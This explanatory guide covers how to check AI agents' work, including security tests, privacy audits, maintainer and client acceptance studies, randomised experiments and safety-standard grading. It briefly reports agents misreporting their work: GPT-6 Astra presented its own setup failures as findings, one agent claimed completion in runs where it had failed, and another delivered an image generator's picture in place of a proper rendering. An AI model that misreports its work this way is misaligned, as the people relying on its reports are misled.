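| The task and selected requirements | 21 | 18 | 10 |
| The task and the weaknesses to be tested | 27 | 23 | 7 |

With the selected requirements, 86% of the working applications resisted every attack, compared with 65% without them. But fewer applications worked, so the number that were both working and secure hardly changed. The functional tests wrongly failed some applications. One required passwords of at least eight characters, so it refused the test's password, "pass1". Other applications contained real errors. Farinha was testing his own security manual, with one attempt per task, so the result is only a reason to try the method. A team that gives an agent security requirements should expect to revise some of its functional tests.

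Requirements don't remove the need to check. In *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, Haynes (2026) of Endor Labs calculates that Fable 5.1 produced secure features for about $10 each, but the same run created roughly $7,800 of review work. People would have to read every patch because the secure ones look like the others. Haynes has a commercial interest in the argument, but it is hard to see how a team without hidden security tests would avoid the problem.

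### What a clean scan or penetration test doesn't show

Automatic scanners reduce the reading a reviewer has to do, but most only compare the code with a library of known dangerous patterns. Von Arx and colleagues note that these tools miss real flaws, report false ones, and perform very differently depending on the programming language and framework. A scanner might confirm that the notes table has a row-level rule without detecting that the rule lets everyone in. It also can't determine whether Ben, as Anna's manager, is allowed to read her notes, because the company has to decide that.

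In a penetration test, people attack the system with its owner's permission. They can find faults that match no known pattern, but the owner limits which parts of the system they can test, which accounts they can use and how long they have. Testers with only one account, for example, can't run the two-account test. Their report also covers only the version they tested, and an agent may change the app again the same day.

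"No faults found" can also mean that the test didn't run. In Farinha's experiment, the security tests were incomplete for 10 of the 28 applications written with requirements, partly because the applications rejected inputs that the attacks needed. The right verdict for such cases is "unknown". A scanner that fails to log in will also report nothing wrong with the pages behind the login. To check whether a scan could have detected a fault, a tester can plant one by removing the row-level rule in a separate copy of the app, then scan that copy. If the result is still clean, the original clean result was no evidence that the rule worked.

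Farinha also points out that finding no known weakness doesn't show that the app meets its security requirements. Suppose a company requires a record of every failed login. A penetration test may not reveal that the record is missing, because its absence gives an attacker no way in. But without the record, the company won't see when someone is guessing passwords.

### Privacy

An app can keep every intruder out and still violate its users' privacy. The notes app might collect a date of birth it never uses, copy the text of notes into its error log, send an advertising company a record of which notes people open, or keep notes after their owners delete them. The two-account test would still pass in all these cases, because Ben can't see Anna's data.

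A sensible place to begin is a data-flow map, which lists each kind of personal data, why the app needs it, where it goes and when it disappears:

| Data | Purpose | Where it goes | When it disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | Logging in | Database, email provider | When the account closes |
| Text of notes | Showing them to their owner | Database, search index, error log | On deletion, except from the error log |
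| Date of birth | None given | Database | Never |
| Which notes a person opens | None given | Advertising company | Unknown |

Three of the four rows already contain a fixable problem. But if the agent wrote the map from its own understanding of the app, the map is asserted evidence, and the most important row may be missing. The tester needs to observe where the data goes.

The tester can reuse the unusual phrase from the two-account test to check where private text ends up. Anna saves a note containing "copper walrus 4417", edits it, searches for it and deliberately causes an error. The tester then looks for the phrase in the logs, the error reports and all the traffic that leaves the system. Watching only the browser would miss data that the server sends directly to another company. Encryption can also hide the phrase, so the tester should record the traffic before the app encrypts it,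 or route it through a tool that can decrypt it. A simple search will still miss compressed or re-encoded text, so a connection to a company that isn't on the map needs an explanation even if the search doesn't find the phrase.

For a deletion test, the tester first searches every storage place for the phrase and records where it appears. Anna then deletes the note, and the tester repeats the search. If the first search never found the phrase, the second can't show that deletion removed it. Many apps only mark a note as deleted and hide it from the page, which looks the same to Anna as real deletion. Copies may also remain in the search index, in attachments or with outside companies. Backups usually keep deleted data for a while, so the tester should search again after the last backup containing the note should have expired.

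To decide whether the app should have the data at all, someone also has to compare each row of the map with what the app told its users and with the law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, requires organisations to collect personal data for specified purposes, limit it to what those purposes need, and keep it no longer than necessary. Collecting a date of birth for no purpose clearly breaks these rules. Other cases need a lawyer, such as when a customer asks a shop to delete invoices that it may have to keep for the tax authorities.

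### Testing for privacy faults at Meta

Once a team has decided how its code should handle data, it can write tests to catch later changes that break those decisions. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses mutation testing to do this for privacy. The system gives a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, a piece of code and an example of an earlier privacy fault, and the model adds a similar fault to the code. If the existing tests still pass, they have missed the fault, so the model writes a new test to catch it. The system keeps the new test only if it passes on the original code and fails on the faulty version.

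In late 2024, Meta applied the system to 10,795 classes (units of code) in products including WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram. It produced 4,660 faults that the existing tests missed and that a model judged to be real changes in behaviour. From these it generated 571 new tests. Nearly half of them, 277, ran only lines of code that the old tests already ran, so a team that judged its tests by the lines they reach would have discarded them.

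Engineers from WhatsApp and Messenger reviewed 191 of the tests and accepted 140, or 73%. The rate was 90% at Messenger but about 55% at WhatsApp, which Foster and colleagues think may reflect the habits of the two teams. Engineers also rated 175 of the tests for relevance to privacy, and considered only 9% definitely related and another 27% possibly related. They accepted many of the others for covering an awkward case or untested code. The 73% therefore measures whether engineers found the tests useful, and shouldn't be quoted as a success rate for catching privacy faults.

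The faults that the model introduced into the code also needed checking. In 93 of the 381 cases the researchers examined by hand, the model had only added a comment describing a fault, such as a note that the code now skipped a check on inactive users. The team changed the system to remove added comments before comparing the two versions of the code.

Like other tests derived from existing code, these tests treat the code's current behaviour as correct. If the notes app already copies Anna's notes into its error log, a test built this way could expect that copying and fail when someone fixes it. Such tests help prevent new privacy faults after someone has mapped the data and searched the logs, but they can't replace that work.

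## Whether the work is wanted and can be maintained

Even if the shop's invoice button now passes its tests and stops customers from seeing each other's invoices, the shop may have good reasons to reject it. The shop asked for downloads because its business customers' accountants wanted a year's invoices in one file, but the agent built a button that fetches one invoice at a time. Most customers may never look at an invoice after paying. The agent also wrote its own invoice generator beside the existing one, so the next change in tax rules will require changing both, and somebody may forget one.

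Tests can miss all of these problems. The best judges are the people who maintain the code, those who asked for the work and those who use it.

### What maintainers would merge

Maintainers are the developers who look after a project and decide which changes to merge. In March 2026, METR published a study comparing maintainers' decisions with the results of the tests in SWE-bench Verified. It recruited four active maintainers of projects in the benchmark: two from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one from Sphinx, which produces documentation, and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 pull requests by agents, most of which had passed the tests, and either accepted each or requested changes. The agents used five models, the newest of which were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR didn't tell the maintainers which pull requests came from agents.

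The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68%, so acceptance evidently depends partly on who reviews a patch and when. To allow for this, METR divided each model's merge rate by 68%, so a model whose patches the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. The adjusted merge rates averaged about 24 percentage points below the test scores, compared with about 35 points before the adjustment. METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after the adjustment.

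The maintainers rejected patches mainly because they didn't properly resolve the issue, broke other code, or were of poor quality, for example verbose or inconsistent with the project's conventions. Claude Opus 4 had only slightly more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were only about quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality, and GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Claude models. Yu and colleagues' stronger tests rejected only about a fifth of passing patches. Those patches came from different agents, but the comparison suggests that maintainers reject a lot of work for reasons that even good tests don't measure.

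METR doesn't claim that agents can't write acceptable patches. Each agent had one attempt and never saw the maintainers' comments, whereas a human contributor would normally revise and resubmit. Better instructions might also fix many of the quality problems. The maintainers had no live build to consult, though METR told them the patches had passed tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents.

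The human baseline is uncertain too. It rests on only 47 patches, so the 95% confidence interval around 68% runs from roughly 55% to 81%. METR's published error ranges don't include this uncertainty. A model with a raw merge rate of 34% could have an adjusted score anywhere from 42% to 62%. Some maintainers may also have recognised the human patches, since their own projects had merged them, which would make the baseline too high. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. It found an exception on only one of the 27 issues it checked, but OpenAI's audits found many more unfair tests among the benchmark's hardest problems.

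The gap may well be a different size for 2026 models, which write better code. But a benchmark's tests still don't check whether a patch follows the project's conventions, so there is still a reason for a gap.

A maintainer's approval is also only a prediction that the code will be easy to maintain. A more direct check is to ask a developer who hasn't seen the change to make a small follow-up edit. If the shop asks the developer to add a tax number to every invoice and they update only one of the two generators, the duplication is clearly a problem. This check takes a few hours, but it comes too late if other features already depend on the second generator, because removing it then means changing them as well.

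### Work judged by a client's standard

Outside software, the nearest equivalent to a maintainer is a paying client. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 freelance projects, including animations, floor plans, product designs and data analyses. Each has a written brief, the client's files and a finished version by a professional. The professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project and charged a median of $200. An agent gets the brief and the files, and three people compare its work with the professional's. The agent succeeds if most of them think that its work satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's and that a reasonable client would accept it.

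The researchers first tried a detailed rubric for each project but found that work could meet its criteria and still fall below professional standards, particularly in design. An overall judgement took an evaluator 11.4 minutes on average. The evaluators had a professional's version for comparison, which a real client wouldn't have, so a client might need longer or miss more.

The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, mostly because they rejected nearly everything. If each had accepted a random 3% of projects, any two would also have agreed about 94% of the time. But a majority would have accepted only about 0.3% of projects, and the actual rates were between 0.8% and 2.5%, so the evaluators must have been recognising some of the same good work.

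Those were the rates for the 2025 agents. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Part of the increase comes from a better setup, in which a second agent criticises the work and the first revises it. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others, because it costs more to run.

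One project called for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture, but it had used an image generator, and the 3D model the picture should have been rendered from was malformed. A client who looked only at the picture would probably not have discovered the problem until a builder asked for the model.

The Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge that opens the files and decides whether a client would accept the work. The team adjusted the judge's threshold to match human reviewers, who accepted 3.3% of earlier models' projects. The judge then accepted 17.9% of work by GPT-5.5 and 18.8% by Opus 4.8, more than twice the human rates for these newer models, although it still ranked the models in roughly the right order. Anyone using such a judge needs to recheck it against human reviewers whenever the model doing the work changes.

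The index may understate how useful the agents are, since a client might accept slightly worse work at a tenth of the price. It may also overstate their usefulness. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, whereas much of a real job is finding out what to do.

In the *GDPval* benchmark (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals from 44 occupations compared unlabelled work by models and human experts on 220 tasks, taking over an hour per comparison. They rated 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the expert's. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released soon after Opus 4.1, succeeded on 2.1% of the Remote Labor Index.

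The tasks explain much of the difference. The GDPval tasks take an expert seven hours on average and come with their full context, and many of them call for documents, slides or spreadsheets. The question is also different, because someone can prefer one of two reports and still want neither. The professionals agreed with each other only 71% of the time, so one client's verdict on this kind of work is weak evidence of what another would think. There is less evidence about newer models. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points above its predecessor on GDPval v2, OpenAI's internal successor to the benchmark, but a client can't work out from the difference between two models how much of the work is acceptable.

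Epoch AI gave six recent models 11 tasks from its own staff's work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items that an employee would have to meet. The work on every task would still have needed revision or been rejected if a person had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but gave them too small a budget, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, which would have misled anyone who read the results without the setup.

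Epoch had removed a simple chart-making task from the set because Fable 5.1 now does it acceptably most of the time, and the staff have partly automated it. So the remaining tasks were selected partly because models fail them. This also qualifies the later finding in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) that none of six models, including the two in the title, met the standard for employees.

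When work looks finished but isn't, the recipient has to do the rest. *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025) cites a 2025 survey by the coaching company BetterUp and a Stanford laboratory, in which 40% of 1,150 American workers said they had received low-quality AI work in the past month that they or a colleague had to redo. These are the recipients' own accounts, and BetterUp sells services to employers, but a client's acceptance rate doesn't measure this extra work.

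### More code, few more users

Even work that a client or maintainer accepts may find no users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub as they adopted three kinds of AI tool: automatic completion of code, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. They matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active in the same week one year earlier, when fewer people were using such tools. These are the estimated combined effects of all three:

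| Measure of output | Multiple of the earlier level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases, the versions that developers publish for others to use, rose by only 30%. The tools weren't assigned at random, so some developers may have adopted an agent because they were about to start a busy period. Demirer and colleagues tested for this bias by applying the same method to coding tools without AI, and by checking that adopters and their matches had followed similar trends beforehand. Such a bias would also have to affect commits much more than releases to explain the gap between the two increases.

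Their explanation is that people still have to review, combine and release the code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human work at the next. Elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another, and at zero, extra code would be useless without extra human work. Suppose code C and human work H both start at 1 and matter equally. With an elasticity of 0.25, the standard formula is:

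output = (½ × C⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If C doubles and H stays the same, output rises by 21%. Even if C grows without limit, output rises by only 26%. The equal weights are illustrative, and the full model has several stages, but the formula shows how a huge increase in code can produce only a modest increase in finished software.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and the software site SourceForge. The number of new apps has risen sharply since mid-2025 in the Apple and Chrome stores, slightly on Google Play and hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, hasn't risen on any of the four. A larger share of new apps now fails to reach even a modest audience.

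This doesn't prove that the extra apps are bad. People have limited time for new apps, and good ones can take longer than three months to find an audience. The data also leave out software that companies write for themselves, which may be worth having even if only six people use it. But a developer who publishes an app because it works has little reason to expect anyone will use it.

### Acceptance criteria agreed beforehand

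The cheapest protection against a misread request is a short list of acceptance criteria, the conditions under which the requester will take the work, agreed before the agent starts. For the invoices, the list might be:

1. A customer can download all of a chosen year's invoices in one file.
2. An accountant whom the shop knows can open the file and use it without help.
3. The code uses the existing invoice generator.
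4. If fewer than 5% of business customers have used the feature after three months, the shop will remove it.

The first item would have exposed the misreading before the agent wrote any code. The third gives a reviewer a clear reason to reject a second generator. The fourth commits the shop to a decision that will be harder to make after people have worked on the feature.

Criteria should be written before the work begins, because someone who writes them after seeing the work tends to describe what it already does, as early versions of Rosset and colleagues' verifier did. Drawing up the list beforehand takes perhaps an hour of conversation, while having that conversation after delivery may mean starting the work again.

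Stating the context also helps the agent. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse on GDPval tasks when they were given less context. More capable models may still need it. In a November 2026 review, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants. That is one commentator's impression, but if it's right, written criteria are a useful precaution that takes little effort.

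Criteria can't capture everything, as the failed rubrics for the Remote Labor Index show, and they also contain the requester's mistakes. If the shop is wrong about what accountants need, the agent can meet every item on the list except the second, which requires an accountant to try the file.

### Watching people use it

In a user trial, people who didn't build the product try to do something with it while someone watches. The shop could tell a business customer, "Your accountant wants last year's invoices," and then give no further help. If the customer searches the account page for two minutes and then emails the shop, the invoice button is in the wrong place. Its developer would probably not notice this, because they already know where the button is.

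Usage records are better evidence that customers want a feature than their statements that they would use it. Such a statement is a prediction, often made to be polite, whereas the records show who used the feature and who came back the next month.

A few people can usually find common problems. If a problem affects one customer in four, the chance that at least one of five randomly chosen customers hits it is 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 76%. For a problem that affects one in twenty, the chance is only about 23%. Five successful trials are weak evidence that the feature suits everyone, and weaker still if the five are the developer's friends.

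A trial of this size takes a day or two, including finding participants. It is most useful before the agent has finished, when a rough version or even a drawing of the page can show that people don't understand it. After launch, customers may have built routines around the awkward version, and changing it will annoy them.

A trial can show that people are able to use a feature, but not whether they would use it without being asked. To find that out, the shop has to release it to some customers and look at the records. Even heavy use doesn't show that the feature improved anything, since the same customers may have been just as happy to get their invoices by email.

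### Randomised comparisons of versions

To measure an improvement, the shop can show the button to a randomly chosen half of its customers and compare the two groups. It should choose the measure in advance, such as the share of customers who email to ask for an invoice in a given month. Random assignment should roughly even out other differences between the groups.

Companies that run many such experiments find that most of their ideas don't work. *The Surprising Power of Online Experiments* (Kohavi and Thomke, 2017) reports that at Microsoft about a third of tested ideas helped, a third made no difference and a third did harm. At Google and at Microsoft's search engine, Bing, only 10% to 20% of experiments had positive results. People had thought all these ideas worth building. The figures predate coding agents and come from large companies. Improvements are harder to find in products that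 teams have refined for years, so a small shop's rate could be better.

A well-run experiment is stronger evidence than most checks on an agent's work. A typical design detects 80% of real improvements of the size it was planned for, and wrongly reports an improvement for 2.5% of changes that do nothing. The likelihood ratio is 0.80 ÷ 0.025, or 32. A positive result therefore raises the chance that an idea is good to 94% if a third of ideas are good, and to 78% if only a tenth are.

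Agents make it easy to produce more versions, but a win means less when the team has tried many, just as a pass means less when a test has been retried. If twenty versions all have no effect, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will appear to win, so the team should repeat the experiment on the winner.

The main difficulty is that the experiment needs many users. Suppose 5% of customers email for an invoice each month, and the shop hopes the button will reduce this to 4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, it needs about 6,700 customers in each group, or about 28,000 if the drop is only to 4.5%. A shop with 500 customers can't run this experiment and has to rely on trials and records of use. A larger company has to keep two versions working for weeks and make sure each customer sees only one.

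An experiment also comes after most of the money has been spent, because customers can only respond to a feature that has been built. The button has to be secure before the first customer sees it, because a flaw could leak customers' invoices during the experiment. And a month-long comparison will miss problems that take longer to appear, such as the second invoice generator, which customers won't notice until the tax rules change and their invoices no longer match.

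## Matching the check to the task

A team that ran a month-long experiment and a penetration test on every change would finish very little, so teams have to decide how much to check each one. That depends mostly on what would happen if the change were wrong.

### Four features that set the standard

Four features of a task should decide how strictly to check it:

1. how much harm wrong work would do, and to whom
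2. whether anyone could undo it
3. how soon an error would show
4. whether a good oracle exists

Suppose the shop gives an agent two jobs: changing the colour of the invoice button, and deleting the records of customers who closed their accounts more than seven years ago. Both might take the agent five minutes and end with the same message, "Done." A wrong colour does almost no harm, anyone can see it, and a developer can restore the old one in a minute. If the agent deletes the wrong records, the shop may lose invoices it must legally keep, and the loss may go unnoticed until a tax inspection, after the last backup has expired.

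Delay in finding an error matters because errors accumulate. An agent might put the wrong tax rate on the invoices of a shop that sends 40 a day. If someone complains on the first evening, the shop has to reissue 40 invoices, but if an accountant finds the error at the end of the year, it has to reissue 14,600.

The deletion job at least has a good oracle, because a query can compare every selected record with the closing date before the agent deletes anything. A new slogan has no good oracle, but a bad slogan is easy to replace. The hardest tasks can cause serious harm and have no good oracle. A team can make them safer by letting the agent prepare the work and leaving the irreversible step to a person.

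### When a check pays for itself

These features feed into a simple rule. A check is worth making when:

chance of error × share of errors caught × loss avoided > cost of the check + cost of false rejections

Suppose an agent's work has a 20% chance of being wrong, and a $300 review catches half of all wrong work. If a mistake would cost $50,000, the review saves 0.2 × 0.5 × $50,000, or $5,000 on average, so it is well worth paying for. If a mistake would cost $100, the review saves only $10 on average, which is far less than its price.

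False rejections cost money because somebody has to investigate them. Suppose the check also fails 10% of correct work, and a developer spends $200 worth of time finding out nothing is wrong. This adds $16 per delivery (0.8 × 0.1 × $200). If a mistake would cost only $100, the check would then lose money even if it were free to run.

False rejections by an AI reviewer can cost more than the review itself. In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, Opus at high effort cost $0.12 per review and rejected 55% of wrong patches and 6% of correct ones. If one patch in six is wrong and each false rejection wastes $20 of a developer's time, false rejections cost about $1 per patch, roughly eight times the price of the review. The review is still worthwhile if accepting a wrong patch would cause more than about $12 of damage.

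A second check is usually worth less than the first because fewer errors remain. In the $50,000 example, passing the first check lowers the chance of error from 20% to about 12%. A second, independent check of the same quality would save about $3,000. If it resembled the first and caught only a tenth of the remaining errors, it would save about $600.

Nobody knows these quantities exactly, but a rough estimate is often enough to decide. A $100 check with an estimated benefit of $5,000 would still pay if the estimate were ten times too high. A more serious weakness is that the shop may count only its own losses. If a stranger downloads a customer's invoices, much of the harm falls on the customer, who had no say in the calculation. Where faulty software could injure people, regulators and standards bodies don't let the developer decide by this calculation alone.

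### How safety standards grade checking

DO-178C is the main document that aviation authorities use to approve aircraft software. It has five levels, based on the worst effect a failure could have. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, reconstructs the reasoning behind DO-178C's requirements. The table combines that account with the number of objectives at each level, from Rapita Systems, a software-testing company.

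| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Main additions to the level below |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | None |
| D | Minor, such as a routine change of flight plan | 26 | Requirements that match the aircraft's needs, and tests that the program meets them and copes with abnormal inputs |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 | Detailed requirements, checks of the source code, tests that run every statement |
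| B | Hazardous, such as serious injuries | 69 | Tests that take every decision both ways, more independent verification |
| A | Catastrophic, usually with deaths and the loss of the aircraft | 71 | Tests that show the effect of each condition in a decision, still more independent verification |

Even level D, where a failure would be little more than an inconvenience, requires more than a demonstration. Level A has only two more objectives than level B, but it requires more thorough tests and more independence, meaning that the person who verifies an item can't be its author. By Rapita's count, 33 objectives require independence at level A and 5 at level D. Other published counts are slightly lower.

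To see how the tests become stricter, suppose the shop's code displays an invoice if the logged-in user is the customer or the customer's accountant, and otherwise does nothing.

| Test | Customer? | Customer's accountant? | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Invoice appears |
| 2 | No | No | Nothing appears |
| 3 | No | Yes | Invoice appears |

Test 1 runs every statement, as level C requires. Tests 1 and 2 together make the decision come out both true and false, as level B requires. Level A also needs test 3, because the first two don't show whether the accountant condition has any effect. If the agent had looked up accountants in the wrong field, so that the condition was never true, only test 3 would fail. But all three would pass if the agent had forgotten to remove access for accountants whom the customer has dismissed, because the tests cover only code that exists.

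IEC 61508 is a general standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that shuts down a tank when the pressure gets too high. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 4 the strictest. Lundteigen's *Functional Safety and IEC 61508* explains that designers must document each step of development at every level, but the required rigour rises from low to high as the level increases. Designers must also choose at least one further measure from a list that includes checklists, simulation, inspections and formal methods, so even SIL 4 doesn't require a mathematical proof.

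The level also affects who does the checking. Sammarco and Fries (2003), in *Programmable Electronic Mining Systems*, adapted the standard for mining machinery, using three levels. At SIL 1, where a failure might cause an injury that needs no emergency treatment, an independent person can assess the system. At SIL 3, where a failure could threaten lives, they recommend a separate department or organisation instead of one independent person. SIL 3 adds design reviews, tests of individual units and a check that the code contains no features that nobody specified. That check would be useful for agents, which sometimes do things nobody requested. Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments* quotes the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, which still ties the assessor's independence to the level.

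Two moderately reliable protections can together meet a strict target. In one of Lundteigen's examples, a tank would reach a dangerous pressure once a year without protection, and the target is once in 1,000 years. An electronic shutdown that fails one time in 100 and a mechanical relief valve that fails one time in ten meet the target together, because 1/100 × 1/10 = 1/1,000. This assumes they fail independently, which is plausible because the valve contains no electronics. A test and a human review would also need to fail independently.

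Holloway and Graydon found that DO-178C often doesn't explain why a set of objectives should be enough for its level. The grading rests on engineering judgement, though that judgement draws on considerable experience. Sammarco and Fries describe safety standards as collections of lessons from deaths, injuries and near misses.

A separate safety assessment, rather than the software team, sets the level. Holloway and Graydon warn that if the assessment wrongly assigns level D to software whose failure could destroy an aircraft, the team is more likely to miss critical errors. A team that follows the guidance may also implement bad requirements correctly and produce a dangerous system.

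Few teams that use coding agents need this much paperwork, but they can borrow the idea that someone other than the agent should set the standard before work starts, based on the worst plausible effect of an error. Sammarco and Fries suggest that novelty, complexity and a lack of experience with similar designs can also justify a more independent assessor. For example, an agent's first database migration should get a closer review than a button similar to dozens it has already added.

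### When a screenshot is enough

Suppose a shop manager asks an agent for a mock-up of a new invoice page to show two colleagues that afternoon and then delete. A mistake would waste a few minutes of the meeting. It would probably be visible at once, and the manager is the best judge of whether the page conveys the idea. If a mistake would cost $20, the illustrative check from earlier is worth $2. Looking at a screenshot is about right, and a security review would be excessive.

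This reasoning can fail in two ways. A mock-up that contains real customer data can leak it, so the manager should use invented names and amounts. People also keep prototypes they meant to throw away. Once the shop wants customers to use the page, the page has to meet the standard for a real invoice page, however good the mock-up looked.

Light checking can also suit permanent work if the team limits the damage in other ways. Suppose a faulty feature would cost $50,000 if every customer received it, and the loss is proportional to the number of customers who do. Releasing it to 1% of them first, with a switch to turn it off, reduces the loss to $500 if the team notices the fault before releasing it more widely. But this doesn't help much with errors that stay hidden, or with harm that the switch can't undo, such as the first 1% of customers reading everyone else's invoices.

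### Minimum checks for eight kinds of task

The table gives a starting point for ordinary business work. A team should do more if an error could cause serious harm.

| Task | Tempting surface evidence | What it misses | Minimum stronger check | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual change | One screenshot | Other screens, long text, controls that don't work | Use the page on a phone and a computer, with awkward content | The person who asked for it |
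| Bug fix | A green build and a confident summary | The same fault in similar cases | A test of the reported case that fails before the fix and passes after it, and a test of a similar case | The person who reported the bug, then a maintainer |
| Port or refactoring | The old tests all pass | Behaviour that no test covers, speed, memory use | Run both versions on the same real inputs and compare | A maintainer |
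| Data migration | "Completed", with matching record counts | Wrong values in the right number of records | Compare every record with the original, and rehearse restoring a backup | The owner of the data |
| Online purchase or booking | A confirmation page | A wrong date, bad terms, a duplicate order | Read the order before paying, then check the account and the card | The person paying |
| Data analysis | A clean chart and a plausible conclusion | Duplicated, missing or misread data | Recompute the main figure from another source or by another method | Someone who knows the data |
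| Login or payment code | A successful login or test payment | What an attacker could do | A two-account test, forged and repeated requests, an independent review | Someone responsible for security who didn't write the code |
| Research claim | A finished paper with code that runs | Whether the evidence supports the claim, and whether the claim is new | A critical reading by an expert on the exact question, with access to the data | Experts independent of the agent |

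A screenshot is fairly good evidence for a visual change, because the claim is about appearance. But it shows only one screen size and one customer's data. An invoice button that fits beside "Ann Lee" may be pushed off the page by a 60-character company name. A few minutes of use would reveal this, and would also show whether the button works from a keyboard. The person who requested the change should judge the result, because the main standard is what they had in mind.

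For a bug fix, the first test comes from the original complaint. Suppose a customer reports that the invoice for a refunded order still shows the old total. The tester reproduces that order, then tries one refunded in two parts, in case the agent handled only a single refund. The customer can confirm that the problem has gone, but a maintainer has to judge whether the fix belongs in the code. An agent's submission of a fix is weak evidence that it works. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes 1,750 runs by four models on 50 tasks. One model submitted work in every run but solved the task in only 44% of them.

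A port or refactoring should leave behaviour unchanged, so the old program's output can be used to check the new one's. The Bun port passed more than a million checks and still introduced at least 19 faults, so it is worth comparing the two versions on real inputs as well. A maintainer is best placed to judge which differences matter. For example, if the old program rounds a total wrongly and customers' spreadsheets depend on that rounding, correcting it may cause problems for those customers. The maintainer can also keep the old version ready in case the new one fails.

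Matching record counts are weak evidence that a data migration is correct. Suppose an agent moves 10,000 invoices to a new database and swaps the day and month in some dates, so that 3 April becomes 4 March. The number of invoices and the total amount still match, but the monthly totals don't. If 1% of the records are wrong, a spot check of 20 random records has an 82% chance of missing all of the errors. A script can compare all 10,000 records with the originals.

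The backup also has to survive the agent's mistakes. Jarmak describes a database incident in which the same failure could reach both the main data and the data needed to recover it. She points out that warning an agent in its prompt doesn't remove its ability to do damage. The backup should be stored where the agent can't change or delete it, and somebody should restore it once before the migration starts. The data's owner should approve the switch because they know which records the business can't lose.

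The main check on an online purchase should happen before the agent pays. If the agent books a non-refundable hotel room for the wrong night, the confirmation page may show the mistake, but only after the money is spent. The buyer should see the item, date, total and cancellation terms before payment, though this may not be worth the interruption for a cheap book with free returns. An agent may also pay twice if it crashes before recording the first payment and then restarts. Jarmak proposes giving the order an identifier that stays the same across retries, so that the seller's system can detect a repeat. If the seller doesn't support this, the agent should look for an existing order before it tries again.

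Errors in data analysis are easy to miss because a chart can look right even when its numbers are wrong. Suppose the shop had 100 orders of $50 last month, worth $5,000, and ten customers paid in two instalments. If an agent matches orders to payments and adds up the order values, it counts those ten orders twice and reports $5,500. Checking the total against the shop's bank records would expose the error, which rerunning the code would only repeat. Someone who knows the data might also remember that customers can pay in instalments. In Epoch's test of office work, counting the runs that had returned an answer would have revealed that GPT-6 Astra was reporting a budget problem as a finding.

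Login and payment code deserves a strict check even when the change is small, because attackers look for errors that ordinary users never run into. Many shops learn that a customer has paid when the payment company sends their server a message. If the server accepts such messages without checking who sent them, an attacker can forge one and get the goods without paying. A successful test payment doesn't reveal this flaw. The tester should send a forged message, then send a genuine one twice to check that the shop ships only one order. The person who wants the feature launched is a poor choice to approve it, because customers would bear much of the harm.

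### A research claim with working code

Research often can't be checked by anything better than an expert's judgement, although a proof checker can verify a theorem. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents do when there is no better check. They used the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data in a table differ from the data a model learned from. An agent using Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 to spend on model use and separate credits for computing. The researchers who had written the original paper then graded the agent's paper as conference reviewers would.

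The original authors rejected both of the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, even though the surface evidence was good. The agents had surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, run hundreds of experiments, written complete papers and supplied code to reproduce every result. People patched one software bug, extended the deadline and asked for clearer writing, but the agents otherwise did the engineering themselves.

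In the paper on changing data, the agent tested a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no signal of this kind would help. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Rerunning the code would have reproduced the failures, but the conclusion would still have been unsupported.

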